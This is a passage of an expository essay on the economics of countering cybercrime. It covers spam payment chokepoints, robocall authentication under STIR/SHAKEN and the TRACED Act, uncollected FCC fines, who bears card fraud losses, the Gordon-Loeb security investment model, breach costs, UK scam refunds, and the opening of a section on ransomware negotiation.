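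The card networks tried a narrower version. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. Brand owners could now buy a counterfeit from a site, use the charge to identify the seller's bank, and complain to the card network, which would press the bank to act. Each purchase cost a few tens of dollars. The seller could lose weeks of business and the money its bank had held back to cover refunds, a sum that could exceed $1 million.

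In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results by placing 429 successful orders over two years with 40 "affiliate programs", the businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission, typically 40% on drug sales. The largest effect was on counterfeit software. One large software company pursued every program that sold its products and complained again whenever a seller found a new bank. A participant in an underground forum soon wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

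The pharmacies mostly survived. Some began phoning customers or requiring identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card system, or replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to give the brand's owner fewer grounds for complaint.

Complaints look less effective in the figures for individual merchant accounts than in the software campaign. After an account that had drawn a complaint went out of use, the program moved to a new bank in 69% of cases, compared with 45% for accounts with no complaint. The researchers could make no further successful purchase in 21% of cases, compared with 18%. For software alone, the figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% represents only six of sixteen accounts. Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the evidence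 that they forced sellers to close comes mainly from the software campaign, where the pressure was sustained.

Brand owners also had no particular reason to end spam. Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other companies' products. A complaint system with a wider purpose might have achieved more, but only against spam that sells something by card, not against messages that steal passwords.

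### The costs of containment

Filtering worked well enough that pressure to try more difficult measures faded. In the same March 2009 post that reported spam's recovery from the McColo shutdown, Google described spammers as "clearly here to stay" and invited companies to buy its filtering service. The offer was reasonable for a company that sold filtering, and it was also close to what absorption means, which is accepting spam as permanent and paying to manage it.

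The harm from filters that block good mail is difficult to measure because the people who lose messages often never learn of it. If an office of 1,000 people receives 50 good messages per person each day, a filter that wrongly blocks one in a thousand loses 50 messages a day, including some newsletters and some job offers. Blocklists can also block a small business's mail because it shares an internet address with a spammer, and the business may find out only when customers ask why it never replied.

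Filtering also favors large providers. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts can recognize a spam campaign from its first few thousand messages, while someone running a mail server for a small firm sees only a handful. Reiley and Rao concluded that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers. Those providers can now set conditions for everyone else, as Google and Yahoo did in 2024. The conditions have been sensible so far, but a sender who thinks a rejection is unfair has little recourse beyond the provider's support forms.

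Even very accurate filters let through a lot of dangerous mail. When Google announced its bulk-sender rules in October 2023, it said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million more would get through every day. Filters are best at recognizing messages that thousands of people receive. They are more likely to miss a scammer's single message to one accountant, sent from a supplier's hijacked account with valid authentication and ordinary wording.

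Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. It gave intruders their initial access in about 16% of the breaches that Verizon analyzed for its 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, excluding breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse.

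## Robocalls: why a new law and caller authentication did not end them

An email provider can examine a message before deciding whether to deliver it, but a phone company has to connect a call before anyone speaks. It therefore has little information about the call except the calling number and the company that passed it on. American efforts against robocalls have concentrated on making that information reliable. More than half of calls now arrive with a digital signature, but Americans receive only about a sixth fewer robocalls than in 2019.

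### Cheap calls and false numbers

On the traditional phone network, a business making a thousand calls at once needed a thousand lines and paid by the minute for long distance. With internet calling, or voice over internet protocol (VoIP), one server can place thousands of calls at once, and wholesale carriers charge a fraction of a cent per minute.

Suppose a carrier charges half a cent a minute, bills in six-second steps and charges nothing for unanswered calls. If a scammer dials a million numbers, and 200,000 people answer and hang up within six seconds, the bill is $100. Victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), so one average loss would cover almost forty such campaigns. The scammer still needs someone to talk to the people who stay on the line, which probably costs much more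 than the calls. AI may reduce that cost. Panelists in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026) warned that anti-fraud tools couldn't keep up with scammers who combine AI with cheap calling.

VoIP also made caller ID easy to fake. The calling number is a field in the message that sets up the call, and the caller's software can fill it in. This has legitimate uses, such as letting a doctor who phones from home show patients the clinic's number. But a scammer can just as easily display a bank's number, or a different local number for every call, which makes a blocklist of known scam numbers nearly useless.

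### One call through STIR/SHAKEN

Congress responded with the Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act, or TRACED Act, which became law on December 30, 2019. It requires carriers to authenticate caller ID on the parts of their networks that use internet protocol. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave the largest carriers until June 30, 2021, and many smaller ones longer. The agency must also assess every three years whether authentication works, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Two Periodic TRACED Act Obligations* (2025).

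The carriers use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The office's phone company, the originating carrier, checks that the office is its customer and has the right to use the number the patient will see. It creates a small data file with the calling number, the number dialed, the time and a grade for how much the carrier knows about the caller. It signs the file with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.

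Any carriers in between pass the file along. The patient's carrier looks up the matching public key and checks the signature, much as an email provider checks a DKIM signature. The check fails if someone changed the calling number along the way. The patient's carrier can then put a check mark beside the number, label the call as likely spam or block it.

The grade is called an attestation level. The dentist's call gets an A because the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A carrier should give a B if it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, as can happen when a call center phones on behalf of a client. A C means the carrier knows only where the call entered its network. Calls from abroad often get a C from the gateway carrier, the first US company to handle them.

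A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, 11 companies issue these certificates, and an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting one. The authority can expel a carrier that signs dishonestly.

Signatures also help investigators. The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom runs, traces a suspicious call by asking the carrier that delivered it which company handed it over. It then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the caller's own carrier. If the signature is intact, investigators can go straight to the carrier that signed. USTelecom's *ITG 2022 Year in Review* (2023) lists investigations by all 50 state attorneys general into 20 gateway carriers among the results of this work.

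### What a signature leaves out

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only over internet protocol, and the signature is lost if the call crosses even one older link. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Eleven months earlier, the share was 38.0%, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

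The gap in call signing is mostly among smaller carriers. In 2025, carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the largest networks but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, according to TNS, which sells call analysis to carriers. Some signatures may be lost deliberately. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some carriers were sending calls over older links to hide who had signed them.

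Another problem is that the originating carrier chooses the grade and earns money by carrying calls. TransNexus ranks carriers by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. The worst ten gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026, down from 89.4% in September 2025. When the FCC asked whether authentication was working, five respondents complained about undeserved A grades and eight about older network links, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

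Even a correctly assigned A attestation shows only that a known customer is using a number it has a right to use. A scammer who rents a real number from a careless carrier can qualify. Email authentication has the same weakness, which better signatures cannot fix.

Calls with lower grades are more likely to be robocalls. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But a carrier that blocked every C call would block about twelve other calls for each robocall it stopped. A calls are also so much more common that they accounted for about two in five of the graded robocalls. The grade is therefore useful as one piece of evidence in a filter, but not as the sole basis for blocking calls.

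### Robocalls since 2019

The longest series comes from YouMail. ScamVerify's website gives YouMail's figures for 2019 and 2020, but it is a weak source because its table mixes all robocalls with unwanted ones. AARP reports the figure for 2021, Telecompetitor reports those for 2024 and 2025, and ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports the latest.

| Period | Robocalls (billions) | Monthly average (billions) |
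|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.5 | 4.9 |
| 2020 | 45.9 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 50.5 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 52.8 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 52.5 | 4.4 |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 48.7 | 4.1 |

Monthly totals vary more. Americans received 4.9 billion robocalls in February 2019, according to Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019), and almost exactly as many in October 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall Research Sees Decline for 2024, Despite October Increase* (2024). YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reported that the total reached about 5 billion in April 2025, then fell for six months to just under 3.8 billion that October. YouMail's count was back up to 4.25 billion in June 2026 and 4.35 billion in July.

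Unwanted calls rose 15.6% in 2025 to 29.6 billion, the most in four years, according to ScamVerify. They have probably fallen since. Telemarketing and suspected scam calls totaled 2.13 billion in July 2026, an annual rate of about 25.6 billion, which is roughly the 2024 level.

### Fines that nobody collects

Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC ordered robocallers and other violators of telemarketing law to pay $208.4 million. The government collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000, according to records obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* and republished in Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*. The FTC, which takes its cases to court, had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won or sought since 2004, or about 8%.

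The FCC can't sue to collect its own fines. It refers unpaid ones to the Justice Department, which can settle or drop them, and many robocallers are individuals or small companies that couldn't pay in full anyway. The agency has still kept imposing very large fines, including more than $500 million in less than a year, according to a 2023 FCC letter. In 2022 and again in 2023, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked Congress for the power to collect the money in court (*Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, 2022, 2023).

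The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's fines on June 4, 2026, but on terms that make them weaker than they look. Although the Court had ruled two years earlier that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud without a jury, it reached the opposite result for the FCC, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), it did so because a company doesn't have to pay an FCC fine until the government has proved its case again before a jury. A company can therefore refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues, which it has five years to do, as Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* pointed out. This makes little difference to a scammer who was going to ignore the fine, but it may matter more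 for carriers with money, which now have a better reason not to pay.

### The car-warranty calls

The FCC has had more success by ordering carriers to stop carrying a particular caller's traffic. Its best-known target was an operation run by Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, whose recordings warned people that their car warranty was about to expire. According to the FCC (2023), it made more than five billion calls to over 500 million numbers in three months of 2021 and displayed more than a million different caller IDs. Both men were already banned from telemarketing for life.

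On July 7, 2022, the FCC told eight carriers to stop serving the operation and allowed every other carrier to cut it off. The eight failed to respond as required, according to tlp.law's *FCC Order re* (2022). On July 21, the FCC (2022) ordered all US carriers to stop carrying the calls, its first such order.

Car-warranty calls then fell by 99%, a figure the FCC took from Robokiller, which makes a call-blocking app. Robokiller's *Car warranty robocalls plummeted in late 2022* (2022) estimated that the calls dropped from nearly 1 billion in June to fewer than 7 million in September.

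YouMail's figures suggest the order had less effect. It estimated that warranty calls fell from nearly 30 million a day before November 2021 to about 5 million in June 2022, according to The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*. They then fell below 1 million a day, and YouMail dated the end of the main campaign to July 18, three days before the order. If this is right, nine months of earlier pressure caused most of the decline, and the threat of July 7 caused much of the rest. The two companies' estimates for June differ by a factor of about six, so the order's exact effect is uncertain. But both companies found that the calls nearly disappeared, which no fine had accomplished.

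In 2023 the FCC fined a robocall operation $299,997,000, the largest fine in the agency's history. If paid in full, the fine would come to about six cents for each of its five billion calls.

The FCC also credited blocking with an 88% fall in scam calls about student loans. But both campaigns were unusually easy targets because a single operation made so many of the calls. Investigators had to find only one group of companies, and carriers could recognize its traffic.

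The total number of robocalls didn't fall by the same amount. Warranty calls, at nearly 30 million a day, had made up more than a fifth of YouMail's total in 2021. If nothing had replaced them, Americans would have received about 40 billion robocalls a year, but the annual total stayed above 50 billion through 2025. Other callers, some of them legitimate, made up the difference, much as other botnets replaced the spam that stopped when McColo went offline.

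### Making carriers responsible for each other

Much of the FCC's recent work has targeted the carriers that let bad calls in, which seem to be few. An analysis by David Frankel of the conferencing company ZipDX, which the FCC cited in its May 2026 proposal, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined, and 45 for 90%. The FCC's database lists 10,872 phone companies. At first sight, these few carriers look like a chokepoint similar to the three banks that handled payments for most spam-advertised products.

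A carrier is easier to replace than a bank. Someone can quickly set up a small VoIP company and connect it to a larger carrier, which wants the revenue and has little reason to ask questions. If the company gets into trouble, they can start another. Consumer advocates told the FCC about SK Teleco, a company whose scam calls investigators had traced repeatedly. The carriers that received those traceback requests kept accepting its calls.

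The FCC already requires carriers to take "reasonable and effective steps" against companies that send them large volumes of illegal calls. Under its proposal, a carrier would have to collect and verify specific information before accepting another company's traffic, including a real business address, bank details, the names of everyone who owns at least 10% and any recent investigations. It would then have to monitor the traffic and act on what it found. These rules would make it slower and more expensive for an offending company to return under a new name. If the FCC adopts the rules, carriers would have at least a year before they took effect.

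Other changes are in force or close to it. Since September 2025, FCC rules have required carriers to choose attestation levels themselves and sign calls with their own certificates, even if they hire another company to do the technical work (FCC, 2025, *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules*). In December 2025, the FCC tightened the conditions for VoIP companies that get phone numbers directly (FCC, 2025). In November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US numbers, partly over fears of espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). It is also considering a public scorecard rating how well carriers deal with illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

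Enforcement will matter more than the wording of the rules. The FCC removed large numbers of companies from its database in 2025, which should have stopped other carriers from accepting their calls. But few of them lost the ability to sign calls as a result, according to the governance authority's annual report (STI-GA, 2026). In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), the FCC commissioner described carriers' adherence to the authentication rules as "inconsistent" after roughly five years. *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that state attorneys general were still asking the FCC in September 2026 to make carriers vet each other properly.

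### Whether there would have been more calls without the law

A defender of the TRACED Act could call steady volume an achievement, because robocalls were growing quickly when Congress passed it. YouMail counted nearly 48 billion in 2018 and 58.5 billion in 2019, a rise of 22%. Six more years of growth at that rate would have meant about 190 billion in 2025, or one and a half calls a day for every American.

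That kind of growth rarely lasts, since people stop answering and callers compete for the same victims. The law also doesn't deserve most of the credit, because the largest fall came in 2020, before any carrier had to sign calls. The pandemic's disruption of call centers explains that fall better. Volume rose again in 2021, the year the largest carriers had to begin signing calls.

Evidence about which carriers the calls come from is more favorable to caller authentication. The seven largest carriers originated 8% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2022 and only 2% a year later, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023), which partly credited STIR/SHAKEN. But their share would also have fallen if scammers had moved to smaller carriers. *Ringing in Our Fears*, from the consumer group PIRG, cites a 47% drop in scam robocalls within about a year, though the collapse of the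 car-warranty operation may account for much of it.

Scam calls would probably be somewhat more common today without the Act. Signatures make calls easier to trace, and scammers who have to rent real numbers pay more than those who can invent them. The size of this effect can't be measured from the volume figures, which also provide no evidence that the Act raised the removal rate enough to end the problem.

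Some scammers have also moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Americans reported losing $470 million to scams that began with a text in 2024, according to the FTC, more than five times the 2020 figure. A reliable count of the messages themselves is harder to find. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) gave 29.6 billion as the number of scam robocalls and texts combined in 2025, but ScamVerify gave the same number for calls alone.

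A scammer who switches from calls to texts lowers the robocall figures but does not necessarily take less money. The switch also gets around the main habit people have developed to protect themselves, not answering unknown callers, because a text appears on the screen without being answered. In October 2026, WJR was still telling its audience that this habit was the best defense.

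## Card fraud and the treatment of cybercrime as a business cost

American cardholders have needed few habits to protect themselves from fraud, because the law puts most of the cost on companies. In 1970 Congress limited a credit card customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A 1978 law gave debit cards weaker protection. A customer who reports a lost debit card within two business days can lose at most $50, but after that the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report a fraudulent charge within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose more.

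A company that has to pay for fraud can weigh it against its other costs. Suppose an online shop with $10 million in annual sales loses $30,000 a year to stolen cards. A stricter filter would cut that loss by $15,000 but would also reject 1% of good orders. At a profit margin of 20%, the rejected orders would cost the shop $20,000 in profit, so it keeps the old filter and budgets for the fraud.

### Who pays for card fraud

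The industry measures fraud in cents per $100 spent. The worldwide rate was 6.4 cents in 2024, down from 6.6 cents in 2023 (Nilson Report, *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, 2026). Losses totaled $33.41 billion in 2024, and *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (Nilson Report, 2026) lists card issuers, merchants and payment processors as bearing them. Nearly 42% of the losses were in the United States (Nilson Report, 2026).

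American debit cards have done much worse than the worldwide average. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which covers cards from the larger banks, gives the total fraud rate and the share that each party bore. Multiplying the two gives each party's loss in cents per $100 spent:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
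| Card issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 17.6 |

Banks' own fraud losses barely changed in twelve years, while total fraud more than doubled. Banks also recover much of what they lose. Federal rules let the larger ones charge merchants up to 21 cents per debit purchase plus 0.05% of its value (5 cents per $100). *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, published by the Merchants Payments Coalition, a retail lobby group, describes the 0.05% as an advance payment for the average bank's fraud losses. That charge nearly equals what the banks lost in 2023. Merchants therefore pay for their own share of the fraud and most of the banks' share, and presumably pass much of both on to shoppers.

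Part of the shift in fraud losses to merchants comes from online shopping, where the merchant usually bears the loss. Purchases without a physical card grew from about 10% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34% in 2023. The rise in cardholders' losses is more surprising, because the law limits their liability. The limits apply only to charges the customer didn't authorize, so some of these losses probably fell on people whom a scammer tricked into paying, or whose claims the bank rejected.

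The American rate is also well above that of other countries. The Kansas City Fed compared fraud on in-person purchases and found losses of 1.0 cent per $100 in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area. The US rate in 2023 was substantially higher, even on the debit networks with the least fraud. American companies have learned to budget for card fraud, but they may not have reduced it as far as is practical.

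### How much a company should spend on security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied similar accounting to computer security in general. They asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The company first calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack would cause. For example, a 50% chance of an attack, a 40% chance that it succeeds, and $5 million in damage give an expected loss of $1 million.

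Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but with diminishing returns. As in Becker's model of enforcement, a company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss.

Suppose the company initially expects to lose $1 million, and every $250,000 of spending halves the expected loss. If it spends $250,000, it still expects to lose $500,000, for a total cost of $750,000. If it spends $500,000, it expects to lose $250,000, and the total is the same. The total is lowest, at about $729,000, when the company spends about $368,000 and expects to lose about $361,000. The best budget is therefore about 37% of the original expected loss.

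To see where the 37% comes from, let E be the original expected loss, z the amount spent and k a measure of how well the spending works. The total cost is

z + E × e^(−kz)

It is lowest where kE × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kE)/k. As a share of the original expected loss, the best budget is

z/E = ln(kE)/(kE)

The function ln(y)/y peaks at 1/e, or about 36.8%, when y equals e. If security works better than in the example, the company needs less of it and should spend, for instance, about $190,000 at $50,000 per halving. Security is less worth buying when it works worse. At $500,000 per halving, the best budget is about $236,000, and above $693,000 the company should spend nothing and accept the risk.

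This case is simpler than the two families of curves for which Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit. In one of those families, the company should sometimes leave its most vulnerable information unprotected, because making it even moderately safe would cost too much.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held more generally, and it doesn't. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) gave an example that met all their conditions but called for spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one minor technical condition, the share could get arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples start from curves on which a finite sum removes all the risk. Suppose $900,000 would eliminate the $1 million expected loss, and every dollar up to that point removed an equal part of it. Each dollar would then save about $1.11, and the company should spend the whole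 $900,000.

Willemson also pointed out that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes a real company. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to an actual budget, although a company should still usually spend less than its expected loss.

The model also holds the chance of an attack fixed. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't reduce the number of attackers. This is realistic for almost any single company, but if every company plans this way, they all treat attacks as unavoidable and none of them pays to have the criminals caught.

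### What breaches cost the companies that suffer them

Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated companies' losses from a private database of 12,000 cyber incidents, including data breaches, disruptions, phishing and privacy violations. A typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly as much as a company's annual security budget, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of a company's annual revenue. Romanosky contrasted this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud.

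He concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on data security, and suggested that they might already be doing the right thing. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) concluded more bluntly that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

The findings explain companies' behavior well, but they leave out incidents that companies kept quiet, because the database draws on public sources such as company filings, lawsuits and breach disclosures, according to the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025). If the missing incidents were mostly small, the typical cost would be even lower. Romanosky also counted only what the company paid, including the costs of investigating the breach, notifying customers and defending lawsuits. Low costs gave the company little reason to spend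 more on security, but they don't establish that its spending was right for everyone else.

### The case for spending more on police

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, estimates the costs to society as a whole. It distinguishes criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, indirect losses to society (for example, when people become afraid to bank online), and spending on defense. For tax and welfare fraud, the amounts stolen were much larger than the cost of defenses and enforcement, but for newer crimes such as fake antivirus software, defense and indirect costs were at least ten times what the criminals earned.

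Very little of the defense spending went to the police. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and about $400 million on law enforcement against cybercrime, about half of it by the United States. They warned that many of their figures were good only to an order of magnitude, but thought it was clear enough that society should spend perhaps somewhat less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching and punishing offenders.

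Anderson and a slightly different group repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of payments. The newest computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against them and payment fraud cost tens of dollars. The paper made the same recommendation. Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that Richard Clayton, in the talk presenting the paper, said criminals mostly don't expect to be caught and are mostly right.

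Spending more on defense than is lost to crime can be sensible, since losses might be far higher without it. A better argument for policing than high defense spending is that an arrest protects every potential victim, while a firewall protects only its owner. If a gang threatens 10,000 companies and each spends $1,000 on protection against it, they spend $10 million in total. Catching the gang for $2 million would cost far less, but no company would pay $2 million to save $1,000.

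Anderson and colleagues also argued that a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents, but that police forces saw huge counts of phishing sites and malicious programs and decided the problem was too large for them. This supports more policing, as long as new gangs don't quickly replace the ones that police remove. Spammers recovered within months of losing the hosting company McColo, but they were still free to find another host.

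### From a crime to a question of materiality

Most cybercrime never reaches a court. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has found that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the authorities. Third Way, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2018 that only about 3 in 1,000 malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest, and that the rate could be as low as 1 in 2,000 if unreported crimes were included. These estimates are rough, but even if the arrest rate were ten times higher, a company would have little reason to expect that calling the police would lead to an arrest.

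In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop voluntary security guidelines. Under the resulting risk management framework, published in 2014, organizations decide how much risk they can tolerate and then reduce, avoid, accept or transfer each risk, for example to an insurer. This is sensible advice for a company. But a company can apply the same process to a bank robbery as to a flood, and can complete it whether or not anyone catches the robber.

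The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, took a similar approach to disclosure. In July 2023 it adopted a rule to standardize what public companies tell investors about cybersecurity (SEC, 2023). Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must publicly report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

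Suppose thieves take the records of five million customers from a company with $10 billion in revenue, and the company expects to spend $20 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, on the response. The company must also consider effects that are harder to measure, such as damage to its reputation, but it could reasonably decide that the theft isn't material. The customers' own losses affect that decision only if they are likely to lead to lawsuits against the company or lost business.

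Companies can also report an incident voluntarily while calling it immaterial. In 2026, for example, Upbound Group told investors that several intrusions were "not material" on the facts so far, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. Investors may learn little even from companies that disclose a lot. Adams and Moore (2025), in *Empirical analysis of firms targeted by ransomware*, extracted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from the filings of 61 companies that had suffered ransomware attacks, and observed that such statements are often scattered through long documents full of legal language.

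The rule may not last in its present form. In April 2026 several financial trade groups asked the SEC to drop the annual description (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). By July the agency was planning a broader reform of company disclosures. Thomson Reuters reported in *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* that some commenters wanted to let companies leave out any immaterial information, even where a rule specifically requires it. The present rule may encourage better security by making executives explain themselves to shareholders, but telling shareholders about a crime does little to help the police solve it.

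### Losses that the accounts leave out

*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warned that externalities may lead companies to underinvest in security even when each acts rationally. The costs to other people can easily exceed the company's own. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey in which victims of identity theft spent an average of 68 hours repairing the damage in 2009, although it covered only 203 people, all of whom had sought help. Suppose a breach costs a company $200,000 and exposes 100,000 customers, 1% of whom become victims of identity theft. At 68 hours each, they would spend 68,000 hours repairing the damage. Even at $15 an hour, that time is worth just over $1 million, five times the company's cost.

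Estimates that try to include everyone's losses often rely on surveys, and Florêncio and Herley found in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that one or two unverified answers can account for most of the total. SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes their example of a survey that asks 5,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million. Every dollar reported adds $40,000 to the estimate, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite error cancels this one out.

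Florêncio and Herley's criticism is a good reason to distrust alarming totals, but it doesn't show that the true losses are small. A few victims suffer most of the harm, so a survey that misses them will give too low an estimate. Company losses are similarly uneven. In a Cyentia analysis that Claims Journal (2020) reported, the average data breach cost $19 million, the median was about $200,000, and 90% of breaches cost less than the average. Ten breaches would fit these figures if nine cost $200,000 each and the tenth cost $188 million. The median fairly describes what most companies face, but a country that planned around it would ignore almost all of the damage.

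The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shows how bad the rare cases can be. It began at the end of August 2025 and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that it cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (around $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations. That is slightly more than all 12,000 incidents in Romanosky's database would have cost at $200,000 each. The company reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter that included September, on top of its lost sales.

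Many of the other organizations were suppliers that lost orders because a customer's computers failed, which they could not have prevented. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker to help keep the supply chain going, so taxpayers took on part of the risk too. Gordon and Loeb had explicitly excluded catastrophic losses from their model, because a company that could be ruined by a huge loss shouldn't treat a small chance of it as equivalent to its average cost. In later slides, Loeb repeated the 37% rule for "a wide range of circumstances" but warned that some breaches can threaten a company's survival.

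### Making British banks pay for scams

Societies choose who bears fraud losses, and Britain recently changed its rules for scams that trick people into making a bank transfer. Banks generally had no legal duty to refund these payments because the victims had authorized them. Many banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019, but victims still got back only 67% of the money they lost in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

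Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. The receiving bank's half matters because a scammer needs an account to collect the money, and the bank that provided it previously bore little of the loss.

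Suppose a bank could spend £2 million on better checks of new accounts and prevent 1,000 scams of £10,000 each. When victims bore the losses, the checks would have saved the bank nothing. Under the new rule, they would save it £5 million, half the prevented losses, so they would be worth the cost.

The clearest change so far is in refunds. During the rule's first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases it covered. Since October 2024, banks have also been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer while they investigate, and the new liability gives them a reason to do so.

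The evidence on prevention is mixed. The trade association UK Finance reported that the number of these scams fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. Banks may have become better at stopping small scams than large ones, or scammers may have focused on richer victims. Refunds could make some customers less careful, although the limits on reimbursement should reduce that effect.

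The banks have also taken more interest in where scams begin. The 2024 rule put none of the cost on social media and phone companies, and the banks have pressed them to share it, arguing that criminals find most of their victims through those companies' services.

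## Ransomware payments: how negotiators and insurers made paying routine

Victims of card fraud usually learn of it after the thief has the money, but ransomware victims can decide whether to pay. For early victims, little money was at stake. CryptoLocker, the most successful ransomware of 2013, infected about 234,000 computers in two months and took in about $30 million, an average of $128 per computer. Later in the decade, gangs began breaking into whole organizations and locking thousands of computers at once. In 2021 the insurance company CNA Financial paid $40 million after a single attack, according to *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. As the sums grew, lawyers, investigators, negotiators and insurers built a business around the decision whether to pay.

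### From the hotline to the claim

Suppose ransomware locks the files of an engineering company that has cyber insurance. The company calls a toll-free number provided by its insurer. According to ProPublica's *The Extortion Economy*, the call typically goes to a lawyer with a list of response firms. This lawyer, known as breach counsel, works out whom the company has to notify and often coordinates the rest of the response.

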